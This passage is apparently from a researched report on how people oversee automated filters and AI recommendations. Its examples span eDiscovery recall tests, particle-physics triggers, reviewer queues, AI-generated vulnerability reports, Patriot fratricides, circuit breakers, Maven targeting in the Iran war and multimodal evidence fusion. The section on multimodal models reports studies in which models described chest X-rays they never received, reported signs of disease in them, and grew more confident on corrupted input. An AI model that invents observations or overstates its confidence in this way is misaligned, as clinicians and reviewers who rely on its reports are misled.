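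An elusion test also covers only what reached the filter. For *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a review of published research, a second reader rechecked 122 of 591 excluded papers and restored seven. From this, the review estimates that screening kept 98.6% of the eligible papers returned by the original searches, but the estimate doesn't cover papers the searches missed. Recall rates at successive stages multiply, so if a keyword search finds half of the relevant documents and the software then finds 70% of those, overall recall is 35%.

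### Misses by the reviewers

In the example, the calculation assumed that reviewers had labelled the kept documents correctly. If they mistakenly reject relevant documents, those are lost too, but they never enter the pile that the elusion test samples. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* shows how much this can matter with an invented collection of five million documents:

| | Documents | Relevant, according to samples |
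|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked relevant | 250,000 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 300,000 |
| Nobody read | 4,000,000 | 80,000 |

Testing only the unread pile gives a recall of 76% (250,000 ÷ 330,000). Sampling all three piles gives 37% (225,000 ÷ 605,000). The article is by Douglas Forrest, who advises plaintiffs. Plaintiffs benefit from stricter tests, but his arithmetic is right.

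The same pattern appeared in a real case, in which the law firm Redgrave had 24 reviewers use active learning on 45,004 documents from a public archive about opioid marketing. A sample of the documents the software discarded contained nothing relevant, so the tool reported 100% recall. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection without knowing how anyone had labelled them. The expert judged 73 relevant, and the team had found only 64% of these. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, calculate that the software had shown reviewers 97% of the 73, so the reviewers had seen nearly all the relevant documents that the team missed.

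Some courts now require the broader test. In April 2025, the judge in a US case about insulin prices rejected a defendant's plan to sample only the discards and ordered samples from the full collection. Similarly, a bank that samples only the transactions its software never flagged will not learn about the alerts its analysts wrongly closed. Seeded cases can help find such errors, but a sample of the whole collection directly measures what the software and the analysts missed between them.

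### Looking harder where misses are likely

With a simple random sample, the reader spends most of their time on documents that are obviously irrelevant. Sampling more heavily just below the filter's threshold finds more misses for the same effort. The tester multiplies each group's miss rate by the group's size and adds the results, so the heavier sampling does not distort the estimate.

Suppose 800 of the 900 misses are among 50,000 documents that the filter nearly kept. Sampling 1,500 documents from this group and 1,500 from the other 850,000 would reveal about 24 misses instead of three and reduce the standard error of the estimate from about 520 to 290. However, the 1,500 from the larger group would probably contain no misses, and by the rule of three that group could still hold up to 1,700. Documents that the filter doesn't recognise at all may be far below the threshold, so some of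 the sample has to come from the larger group.

*Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026) describes one such check. A language model had rejected 2,343 research papers twice. Researchers sampled 90 of the high-confidence rejections and found no relevant papers, but they flagged nine of 60 medium-confidence rejections for another look. They then accepted all the high-confidence rejections. That was reasonable for their purpose, although finding none in 90 is compatible with a miss rate of about 3%.

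A second filter that works differently from the first, or uses different data, can find missed documents that sampling would take too long to find. Comparing the two filters' results also gives a rough estimate of the first filter's recall. If the second filter finds 8,000 relevant documents and the first had kept 7,200 of them, the first filter's recall is about 90%. This assumes that the two filters miss documents for unrelated reasons. If neither can read handwriting, both will miss handwritten notes, and the estimate will be too high.

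Comparing several filters with each other has the same limitation. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared a lead reviewer, a team of four assistants and seven runs of language models on 1,131 records. The researchers could measure recall only against 316 papers they had confirmed as eligible, because nobody had verified the records the review dropped.

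Later events sometimes reveal a miss. In breast screening, a woman may be diagnosed with cancer after a clear result and before her next scheduled screen (an interval cancer). In a lawsuit, a document that one company failed to hand over may turn up in a regulator's files or another company's papers. Such evidence costs little to gather and doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion, but it arrives late and covers only the misses that happen to surface. An organisation can learn much more from it by keeping the discarded items with their scores and the filter version, so that staff can find out why the system rejected a case.

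### Language models as reviewers

Redgrave also gave the opioid documents to aiR, a Relativity tool that uses a language model to judge each document. Keeling's *Results Are In*, a summary on Relativity's website, reports 88% recall for aiR and 64% for the human team with active learning. Precision was 29% for aiR and 39% for the team. The tool needed about 18 hours of a lawyer's time, while the team worked about 1,123 hours.

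Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the data and objected that the two figures measure different tasks. The reviewers could reject what the active learning software selected, but nobody filtered aiR's selection. Treating both tools alike changes the comparison:

| Recall | Reviewers have the final say | Software's selection stands |
|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 64% | 97% |
| aiR | 60% | 88% |

The objection is sound, but reaching 97% required people to label some 34,000 documents, roughly nine in ten of them irrelevant, so it is not a practical alternative to aiR. A more useful comparison is with a version of active learning that Cormack and Grossman developed themselves, which roughly matched aiR after they trained it on 2,000 of the reviewers' labels. Unlike aiR, it also let them choose almost any balance between recall and precision. At the Redgrave team's pace, labelling 2,000 documents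 would take perhaps 50 to 65 hours, so aiR still needed less human time in this case.

The expert's judgement was not a perfect standard either. After seeing aiR's reasons for 151 documents that the two had labelled differently, the expert changed ten from irrelevant to relevant. Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that if those changes were right, the expert's first reading had missed at least ten of 83 relevant documents. But no second expert checked whether the new labels were correct, and nobody tested whether aiR's reasons could also lead the expert to change a correct "relevant" label to "irrelevant".

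Results from research screening vary even more. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) found that 46 of 54 classifications by language models, some of them very small, missed more than half of the relevant papers. With a newer model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash Preview, *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) reports recall of 94% to 100% on five public datasets, with four misses among 16,645 records. The best current models may do better, but recall depends on the instructions and the material as well as the model. A good published score is a reason to try a tool, but the organisation still has to sample its own discards. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) reports that, as of January 2026, courts had not ruled on whether lawyers may let a language model make the final decision on relevance.

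### When the discards are gone

Unlike lawyers, who can go back to a discarded document, particle physicists usually cannot recover a discarded collision. At the CMS detector at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, bunches of protons cross 40 million times a second, far too often to record everything. An automatic filter called a trigger selects which events to keep. Its first stage passes on about 100,000 a second and permanently discards the other 99.75% within 3.8 microseconds, according to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025).

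Conventional triggers select events with patterns that physicists expect, such as particles with very high energy. CMS also keeps some events chosen at random, regardless of whether the other triggers select them, to show what ordinary collisions look like. Physicists call these zero-bias data, and can later apply a trigger's rules to them to see which events it would have discarded.

A random sample of events is of little use for finding something very rare. If a billion sampled events showed no sign of a new particle, the rule of three would rule out only particles that appear more than three times per billion events. At 40 million events a second, a particle could appear every eight or nine seconds and still go undetected.

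CMS therefore added two triggers that look for unusual events without a predefined description of them. CMS trains both on zero-bias data. AXOL1TL uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each event into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Because the network is trained on ordinary collisions, it reconstructs unusual ones badly. According to *Proceedings of "Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation"* (2026), the size of the reconstruction error has been the anomaly score since a 2025 update. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) reports that the calculation takes 50 nanoseconds.

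The other trigger, CICADA, works on raw energy readings before other software has sorted them into particles. It is better at detecting many faint, scattered signals, while AXOL1TL is better at detecting compact ones, so each detects some signals the other misses. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026) describes GELATO, a similar trigger developed for ATLAS, another detector at the collider.

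Vami (2026) reports in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* that the two CMS triggers selected more than four billion events in 2024. Events that only they selected made up less than 1% of the first stage's output. Physicists have not yet searched these events for signals that conventional triggers cannot select. Five anomaly searches that used related methods on collisions recorded from 2016 to 2018 found nothing significant. To check that such a method could find something real, researchers hid the labels from one of the methods, and it picked out the top quark, a known particle.

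In simulations, all five methods of searching for anything unusual were less sensitive than a search designed for the particular signal, but more sensitive than a general search. However, a filter designed for one signal can make another harder to find than if no such filter were used. A conventional filter for two-pronged jets of particles helped to find two-pronged signals, but had this effect on three-pronged ones. An anomaly trigger can also miss a new particle that produces ordinary-looking events, because it will give those events low scores.

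An organisation that deletes what its filter rejects is in much the same position as CMS, though usually by choice. Before deleting, it can set aside a random sample of one in every 300 discards. In the example with 900,000 discards, this would supply the 3,000 documents for the elusion test. If it also keeps the discards that look least like its past data, reviewers may notice a new kind of case that is too rare for the random sample.

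## Fit the human role to the time available

The time available for a decision determines what a person can usefully do. The CMS trigger has 3.8 microseconds to keep or discard the data from a collision, so physicists can only write its rules beforehand and study its results afterwards. A bank officer has 30 days to decide whether to file a suspicious activity report and can read the whole case file.

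| Role | What the person needs | Minimum time | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide each case | The original evidence, and a way to get more | A full review, from minutes to days | The case waits, then goes to someone else |
| Approve a recommendation | The evidence for and against it, the age of the data, and the alternatives | Usually minutes, to check the facts that could change the answer | Nothing happens, unless delay is worse than a mistake |
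| Stop an action under way | What the machine is about to do, the time left, and a control that works at once | Seconds for someone already watching, minutes for anyone else | The machine carries on |
| Set limits beforehand | Past cases, and tests of what each limit would have stopped | Days to months | The machine does not start |
| Review afterwards | A log of what the machine did, and what happened next | Hours to months | The machine's permission expires |

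The times are rough planning figures, and a designer should measure them with the people who will do the job. The minimum time has to cover noticing the case, understanding it, deciding and acting. It should also allow for slow responses, for instance by being long enough for 95% of all responses, because a limit based on the average would give many reviewers too little time.

The default matters most when people are likely to run out of time. If nobody can review a case before the deadline, acting is the better default when

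q × B > (1 − q) × H

where q is the chance that the machine's recommendation is right, B is the loss from failing to act on a right one and H is the loss from acting on a wrong one. Take the earlier figures of $5,000 for missing a launderer and $100 for freezing an innocent account. Freezing is then the better default whenever the chance of laundering is above 2%. With a reviewer available, the bank should freeze automatically only above 90%. The $100 also assumes that somebody soon looks at the frozen account and can release it.

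If a recommendation takes effect when a countdown ends, the human is on the loop, even if the procedure calls this approval.

### How long cases wait

A case also spends time in a queue, which reduces the time left for judging it. Suppose five reviewers can each handle 12 cases an hour, or 60 in total, and an average of 58 arrive each hour. The reviewers will still sometimes fall far behind, because cases arrive at random, some take much longer than others, and reviewers cannot use idle minutes to work on cases that have not arrived yet.

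The Erlang C model, named after a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges, gives the average wait. Let a be the number of cases arriving per hour divided by the number one reviewer handles per hour. For five reviewers,

- S = 1 + a + a²/2 + a³/6 + a⁴/24
- X = (a⁵/120) ÷ (1 − a/5)
- chance that a case has to wait = X ÷ (S + X)
- mean wait = chance of waiting ÷ spare capacity per hour

At 50 cases an hour, a is 4.17 and the chance of waiting is 62%. The spare capacity is 10 cases an hour, so the mean wait is 0.062 hours, or 3.7 minutes.

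| Cases an hour | Share of reviewers' time in use | Mean wait | Cases that wait over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 0.3 minutes | 1% |
| 40 | 67% | 1.0 minutes | 6% |
| 50 | 83% | 3.7 minutes | 27% |
| 55 | 92% | 9.6 minutes | 53% |
| 58 | 97% | 27.5 minutes | 78% |

Going from 50 cases an hour to 58 adds 16% to the work but makes the wait seven times as long. A team this close to its limit also recovers slowly. If all five reviewers attend a one-hour meeting, they will need about five hours to clear the backlog at 50 cases an hour and about 29 hours at 58. Above 60 cases an hour, the queue keeps growing.

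These are long-run averages, so a team that starts each morning with an empty queue will do better. The model also assumes that cases arrive independently. If they come in bunches, waits will be longer.

At 58 cases an hour, the manager has four choices:

| Choice | Mean wait | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Add a sixth reviewer | 2.3 minutes | A salary, and time to train someone |
| Narrow the intake to 50 an hour | 3.7 minutes | Nobody reviews the other eight |
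| Accept the delay | 27.5 minutes | Most cases wait over five minutes |
| Spend 4.5 minutes on each case instead of 5 | 4.8 minutes | Reviewers miss more errors |

Spending less time on each case is the most tempting choice. It cuts the wait by more than 80%, needs no budget, and reviewers can do it without telling anyone. Managers can see the wait on their screens, but they can't see the additional errors that reviewers miss unless someone measures them.

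### What hurrying does to a review

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested how time pressure affects experts who receive a machine's advice. The researchers asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI program's estimate. For half of the images in each round, the experts had a ten-second countdown. Some genetic tests need a minimum share of tumour cells, so they counted an answer as correct if it was on the right side of 25%.

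The study measured automation bias by counting the cases in which an expert was right alone but gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it (about 7% each). These totals include assessments in which the program was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must have been higher.

Time pressure did not change the rate but appeared to make the consequences worse. The experts' estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points in the 19 cases with the countdown, compared with 19.4 points in the 19 cases without it. They also moved further towards the program's estimate when hurried. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the estimate) to 1 (adopting it), their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017).

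The increase in reliance is better supported than the increase in severity. Rosbach and colleagues reported the larger errors only as descriptive statistics. The two groups of 19 cases vary so much that the gap of 8.4 points has a standard error of about six, so it could easily be due to chance. No group repeated the task without the program, so ordinary inconsistency between two readings may explain some of the reversals. The researchers also acknowledged that a countdown on each image may feel different from a pile of unread slides.

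The program still helped on average. With the countdown, the mean error across all images fell from 15.3 points to 12.2, and without it from 13.6 to 11.7. A hurried expert with a fairly good program may therefore do better than a hurried expert alone, but be less able to correct the program when it is badly wrong.

### More software flaws than people can check

The same four choices arise in software security, over days and weeks. Much of the world's software depends on open-source programs, often maintained by small teams, whose code anyone can read and reuse. When someone reports a security flaw, a maintainer has to find out whether it is real, whether an attacker could exploit it, and how to fix it.

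AI has made finding possible flaws very cheap compared with checking them. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of one company's program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, checking them would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000. He estimates that assessing a report for curl takes hours to days. Good reports take longer to assess than poor ones, and the fix is usually quick.

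The OpenSSL project, whose software encrypts internet traffic, received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and as many as 70 a month in 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, only 43 of just over 400 reports in 12 months led to a published vulnerability. The others took about as much expert attention, and sometimes more, because showing that nobody can exploit a flaw is often harder than confirming that somebody can.

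Reports also arrive in bunches. In *Daniel's week* for 18 May 2026, Stenberg wrote that curl had received 18 in 24 hours. Two years earlier, that many had taken two months to arrive. One likely reason is that people run the same tools on the same code. According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complained of "enormous duplication" on the kernel's security mailing list.

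Maintainers and the companies that send them reports have tried all four choices.

In March 2026, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from AI and software companies to help maintainers deal with the reports, according to the Atlantic Council. But funding cannot quickly increase the number of people who know a particular program well.

Some companies are limiting the flaw reports that reach reviewers. GitHub, which hosts software projects, now requires anyone who reports a flaw in its own products to include a working demonstration of an attack, which moves some of the checking to the sender. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Google took a blunter approach, which also excludes good reports, and stopped accepting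 submissions to its reward programme for open-source flaws on 1 October (TechRadar, *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*).

The curl team refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 and asked researchers to hold their findings until August, according to *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026). The pause gave the maintainers a rest, but attackers could keep looking for the same flaws. By 24 October, curl was receiving about ten reports a day, according to that date's *Daniel's week*.

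The team then divided the queue by how much harm a delay or a leak could do. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help to assess them. It handles only the serious ones privately. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90% of submissions in recent years were quickly recognisable as less than high severity. The change therefore removes most reports from the private queue, but it also shows attackers some flaws before a fix exists.

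**Less checking.** Anthropic has used its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws and hired six outside firms to check the results. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by the outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reported without the outside review | 3,225 |
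| Fixed | 629 |

The outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic calls human review the limiting step. Anthropic sent most of its reports without that review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything. This shifts review work from Anthropic to the maintainers.

The firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers may never fix. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings among the 7,349 in Anthropic's public ledger. He also counted 217 fixes, while Anthropic's count was 629. Stenberg analysed 34 of the 45 reports that curl received from Anthropic and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities.

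Anthropic has also changed what happens if maintainers do not respond. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that from January 2027 the company will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90. After 15 days without an answer, it will aim to bring in an outside coordinator. The argument for publishing by default is that another model, perhaps an attacker's, will probably find the same flaw.

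The deadline looks feasible for a single flaw. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives two weeks as the average time to fix a serious one, but also reports that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. At that average, a small team that fixes one flaw at a time would need 20 weeks for ten that arrive together, so a deadline for each case makes sense only if it allows for the cases ahead of it in the queue.

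### A minute to decide

In air defence, the whole decision may take only seconds. The American Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, can either fire automatically or be fired by its crew. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March, the software classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to respond. They checked for the signal that identifies friendly aircraft, received none, and fired in what they believed was self-defence. A British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria covered such missiles worldwide and should have been narrower, based on the threat from Iraq. The battery was also waiting for its communications equipment, so the crew did not have the fullest available picture of the airspace.

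A person decided to fire, but the crew could find nothing in that minute to contradict the software. A better data link might have helped them more than a few extra seconds would have. The criteria could have been corrected before the war, when there was plenty of time.

On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. According to Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, the Army had kept launchers on standby after the first accident so that they could not fire by themselves. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, meaning only to prepare for a decision. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready.

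In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, compared nine ballistic missile engagements with about 41,000 coalition flights. With so few real targets, even a very low rate of misclassification endangers friendly aircraft. The task force criticised the largely automatic operation of the missile defences and recommended more crew control. That is reasonable when friendly aircraft far outnumber missiles. But in a mass missile attack, a crew could not approve every shot in time, so commanders need to decide in advance when to allow automatic fire.

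### Limits that need nobody to respond

Stock exchanges use limits of this kind to interrupt trading that is too fast for people to supervise. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close. It stops again at 13%, and at 20% the market closes for the day. Regulators and exchanges chose these thresholds without the pressure of a crash, so nobody has to decide during one whether to stop trading. The 7% limit halted trading on four days in March 2020.

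A pause can help even when it is too short for anyone to study the situation. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, an automatic mechanism paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. According to the regulators' report, selling pressure eased during the pause, and prices then stabilised and began to recover.

Relying on people to step in can be much slower than relying on an automatic limit. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its staff could have stopped the software at any point, but first they had to work out what was wrong. An automatic cap on the firm's total exposure would have stopped the orders without anyone having to diagnose the fault.

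Badly chosen limits can do harm too. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt when share prices fell 5% and a full closure at 7%. Prices reached both limits on the first day and again on the fourth, when the market was open for less than half an hour. The limits were so close together that investors had a reason to sell before the second one stopped trading. Regulators suspended the rule after four trading days. A designer can test limits on old data, but people may behave differently once they know where the limits are.

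### A target every 86 seconds

In the war that began on 28 February 2026, US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System against Iran. The software combines intelligence from many sources and helps them identify and rank targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is an average of one every 86 seconds. In the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, attributes the 1,000 targets to US forces and gives a total of more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about one every four minutes.

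Teams work in parallel, and staff can prepare targets before a war starts, so the average doesn't measure how long anyone had to approve a target. The number of teams needed is the number of targets per hour multiplied by the hours spent on each. The same pace can therefore allow careful review or hardly any, depending on the number of teams. At 1,000 targets a day, checking each for half an hour would keep about 21 teams busy around the clock, while checking each for five minutes would need only three or four.

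The military argues for speed partly on safety grounds. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said that AI had cut work that took hours or days to seconds. The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era* quotes his March statement that it helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Brennan cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who credited AI with cutting the time to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, so that crews could avoid threats. Warning a pilot is much easier to automate than choosing a target, because a false warning usually does less harm than a wrong strike.

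Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes an officer who reviews Maven's recommendations and either authorises a strike or passes it on for further approval. In Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain*, an unnamed official said that people evaluate the recommendations and take responsibility for acting on them. Both accounts describe a procedure with a human in the loop, but such a description cannot establish how long officers spend on a target, what they check or how often they reject a recommendation.

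Critics doubt that the officers have enough time. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the windows for reviewing intelligence were "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow. In the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the analyst Amaral warned that approval could become a formality. Both concerns are plausible, and the pathology experiment gives some evidence that hurried experts rely more on a machine. But the concerns are inferred from the pace of the campaign and from how people behave elsewhere, not from measurements of how officers reviewed targets.

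Feldstein also argued that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. Cooper said that US forces had met their objectives in under 40 days, but O'Connor reports that Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Faster approval achieves little if the remaining targets do not matter, and by July Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, according to Axios reporting that O'Connor cites.

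Evidence from earlier uses of Maven is also incomplete. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there in December 2017, and finds no evidence that the system reduced harm. The number of American strikes that Maven assisted remains classified, so comparing harm before and after its arrival cannot show what caused the rise. The US had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017.

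Shabibi describes a case based partly on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and a commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and badly injured a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. After Maven found the vehicle, someone still had to establish who was in it, and faster detection does not by itself provide more time or information for that.

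Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the results afterwards, not in whether a person or a machine decides. Checking afterwards does not delay strikes, but the review itself can stall. Nearly nine months after the strike on a school in Minab, the Pentagon had not released its findings. Reviewers of targeting decisions would need records of when each recommendation appeared, what the officer looked at, when the officer approved or rejected it, and who was harmed. These records would also show how much time officers really had, which nobody can work out from an average of 86 seconds.

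## Combine images, text, signals and records

An officer reviewing a target may have satellite images, intercepted messages and database records, and a doctor may have a scan, blood results and the patient's account. Researchers call such data multimodal, and they use the term fusion for combining it into one assessment.

A second kind of data can fill gaps in the first. Clouds block satellite cameras but not satellite radar. Two kinds together can also reveal something that neither shows alone. Ships broadcast their position by radio, and radar satellites can detect their hulls. A broadcast from a busy shipping lane looks normal on its own, and so does an empty patch of sea on a radar image. But if the broadcast places the ship in that empty patch, somebody is probably faking its position.

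### Three ways to join the data

| Method | How it works | What a reviewer can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | The system joins the raw data before analysing it, for instance by laying a radar image over a photograph | The original data and the combined picture, but not how much each source contributed to the result |
| Intermediate fusion | The system turns each kind of data into a list of numbers, called features, and draws one conclusion from the joined lists | The original data and the result. The features mean little to a person, but a reviewer can remove one kind of data and see whether the result changes |
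| Late fusion | Separate programs or people draw a conclusion from each kind of data, and a rule combines the conclusions | Each conclusion, and any disagreement between them |

Early fusion needs data that match in place and time. If the radar passes overhead an hour after the camera, moving ships will appear twice. Intermediate fusion is more flexible, and most AI models that accept both pictures and text use some form of it. They convert pieces of an image into the same kind of numbers they use for words.

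Late fusion is the easiest to check and still works when one source is missing, but it can miss patterns that appear only when the sources are examined together. In the shipping example, one program would report a normal broadcast and the other a normal patch of sea, and no rule for combining two "normal" results would reveal the fake position. A designer can use intermediate fusion to find such cases and still give the reviewer a separate conclusion from each source. Doing both costs more to build and run, but without the separate conclusions the reviewer can't tell whether the sources agreed.

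### When two reports count as one

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine evidence, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. For two pieces of evidence,

final odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio of the first × likelihood ratio of the second

A likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the thing sought is present, divided by the probability of seeing it if the thing is absent. If software finds an image match at 50% of real missile sites and 1% of other places, a match has a likelihood ratio of 50.

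Suppose 1 in 1,000 places on a list is a missile site, so the starting odds are 1 to 999. An image match multiplies the odds by 50. On its own, an intercepted message that mentions missiles at the same place would multiply them by 20.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability of a missile site |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| Image match | 50 to 999 | 4.8% |
| Image match and an independent message | 1,000 to 999 | 50% |
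| Image match and a message partly based on it (ratio of 4) | 200 to 999 | 17% |
| Image match and a message that merely repeats it | 50 to 999 | 4.8% |

The message has the full ratio of 20 only if it is independent of the image, meaning that harmless places falsely matched in the image are no more likely than other harmless places to produce such a message. If the sender had only heard about the image match, the message would be just as likely whether the match was right or wrong, so its ratio would be 1 and it would add no evidence. Someone who still counted it at 20 would believe the probability was 50% when it was under 5%.

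Such repetition is hard to notice in a large organisation. An analyst's tentative remark about an image may appear in a briefing, then in a partner agency's report, then in a database, each time with less of the original doubt. A program that adds up supporting entries would count each repetition. The second ratio should therefore measure how much more likely this message is at a real site than at a false match, given that the image already matched.

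### What to record about each item

Each item needs a note of where it originally came from, not just which database supplied it. The system can then avoid double counting by grouping items with the same origin and counting each group once.

Each item also needs the date when somebody last observed the fact, because the date when a clerk saved the record can make old information look new. Suppose 0.5% of the sites on a target list change their use each year. After ten years without a check, 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9%, of the entries would be wrong. On a list of 1,000 targets, that is about 49, and nothing in the entries would identify them.

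The display should show when sources disagree instead of averaging their estimates. If one source gives a 95% probability of a military site and another gives 5%, the average is 50%, the same as if both were unsure. If the sources disagree, somebody should find out which one is wrong, whereas if both are unsure, the reviewer needs more evidence.

A blank field can also mislead, because "nobody looked" and "somebody looked and found nothing" have different effects on the odds. Suppose an image shows a launcher 80% of the time when one is present and seems to show one 5% of the time when none is present. An image without a launcher has a likelihood ratio of 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or 0.21, which cuts the odds that a launcher is present by almost four-fifths. If clouds hid the site, the ratio is 1 and the odds should stay the same. The record therefore has to distinguish between a negative result, a failed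 observation and no attempt.

### How models that read images and text fail

A model that accepts several kinds of data does not necessarily use them all. In 2025, Ailin Deng and three colleagues gave ten models images together with text that was sometimes wrong. When the two conflicted, the models relied on the text far too often, even though the tasks were mainly about the images. Larger language models were only slightly less prone to this. Extra training on examples with varied text reduced the problem. The researchers suggested that the problem may come from the large amount of pure text in the models' original training.

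Models also answer questions about images they have not received. In 2025, Yu Gu and colleagues at Microsoft tested six leading models, including GPT-5, on six sets of medical questions. The models often chose the right answer even after the researchers removed the image. The wording of a question can give away the answer, so a high score on such a test does not show that a model can read scans.

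In 2026, a Stanford group led by Mohammad Asadi found that leading models described missing images in detail and reported signs of disease in them. A model that never received an image ranked first on a standard test of questions about chest X-rays. When the researchers told models that there was no image and asked them to guess, the models' scores fell markedly. A fluent description of a scan is therefore poor evidence that the model examined it. Before the model answers, ordinary software should check that the image file arrived and belongs to the right patient.

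Models also often miss conflicts between sources. In 2025, Qianqi Yan and colleagues planted contradictions in 534 web pages, slides and posters, and the best of the six models they tested found only about half. A model that misses a conflict has no basis for lowering its confidence. In 2023, Huan Ma and colleagues showed that the confidence of some multimodal classifiers could even rise when part of their input was corrupted. This is dangerous in a system that uses confidence to decide what people see.

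These experiments used older models, and current ones may do better. A buyer can check by running the same cases three times: with the correct image, with no image, and with an image from another case. If the answers hardly change, the model is not using the image. In the second and third runs, the model should decline to answer or flag the missing or mismatched image, and its confidence should fall.

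### Clinicians with several kinds of evidence

In a randomised experiment published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether people catch a model's mistakes when they can compare its output with several kinds of data. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

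| Help received | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Standard AI | 2.9 percentage points higher |
| Standard AI with an explanation | 4.4 points higher |
| Biased AI | 11.3 points lower |
| Biased AI with an explanation | 9.1 points lower |

The researchers had built the biased AI to make systematic errors, such as diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were coloured maps of the X-ray areas that influenced the AI. The biased AI's maps could highlight areas unrelated to the diagnosis, but they did not significantly reduce the harm.

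The clinicians reached 73% accuracy without help, and they still had the same evidence when the biased AI misled them. Access to independent evidence is therefore not enough, because people also have to use it before they accept the machine's answer. The experiment may overstate the harm in a real ward, since the cases were written vignettes and the clinicians could not examine a patient or order another test. But its result is consistent with the CheXpert study, in which clinical histories improved radiologists' estimates but an accurate program's predictions did not.

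### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The US targeting database still listed the building as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military, although several other sources contradicted that entry.

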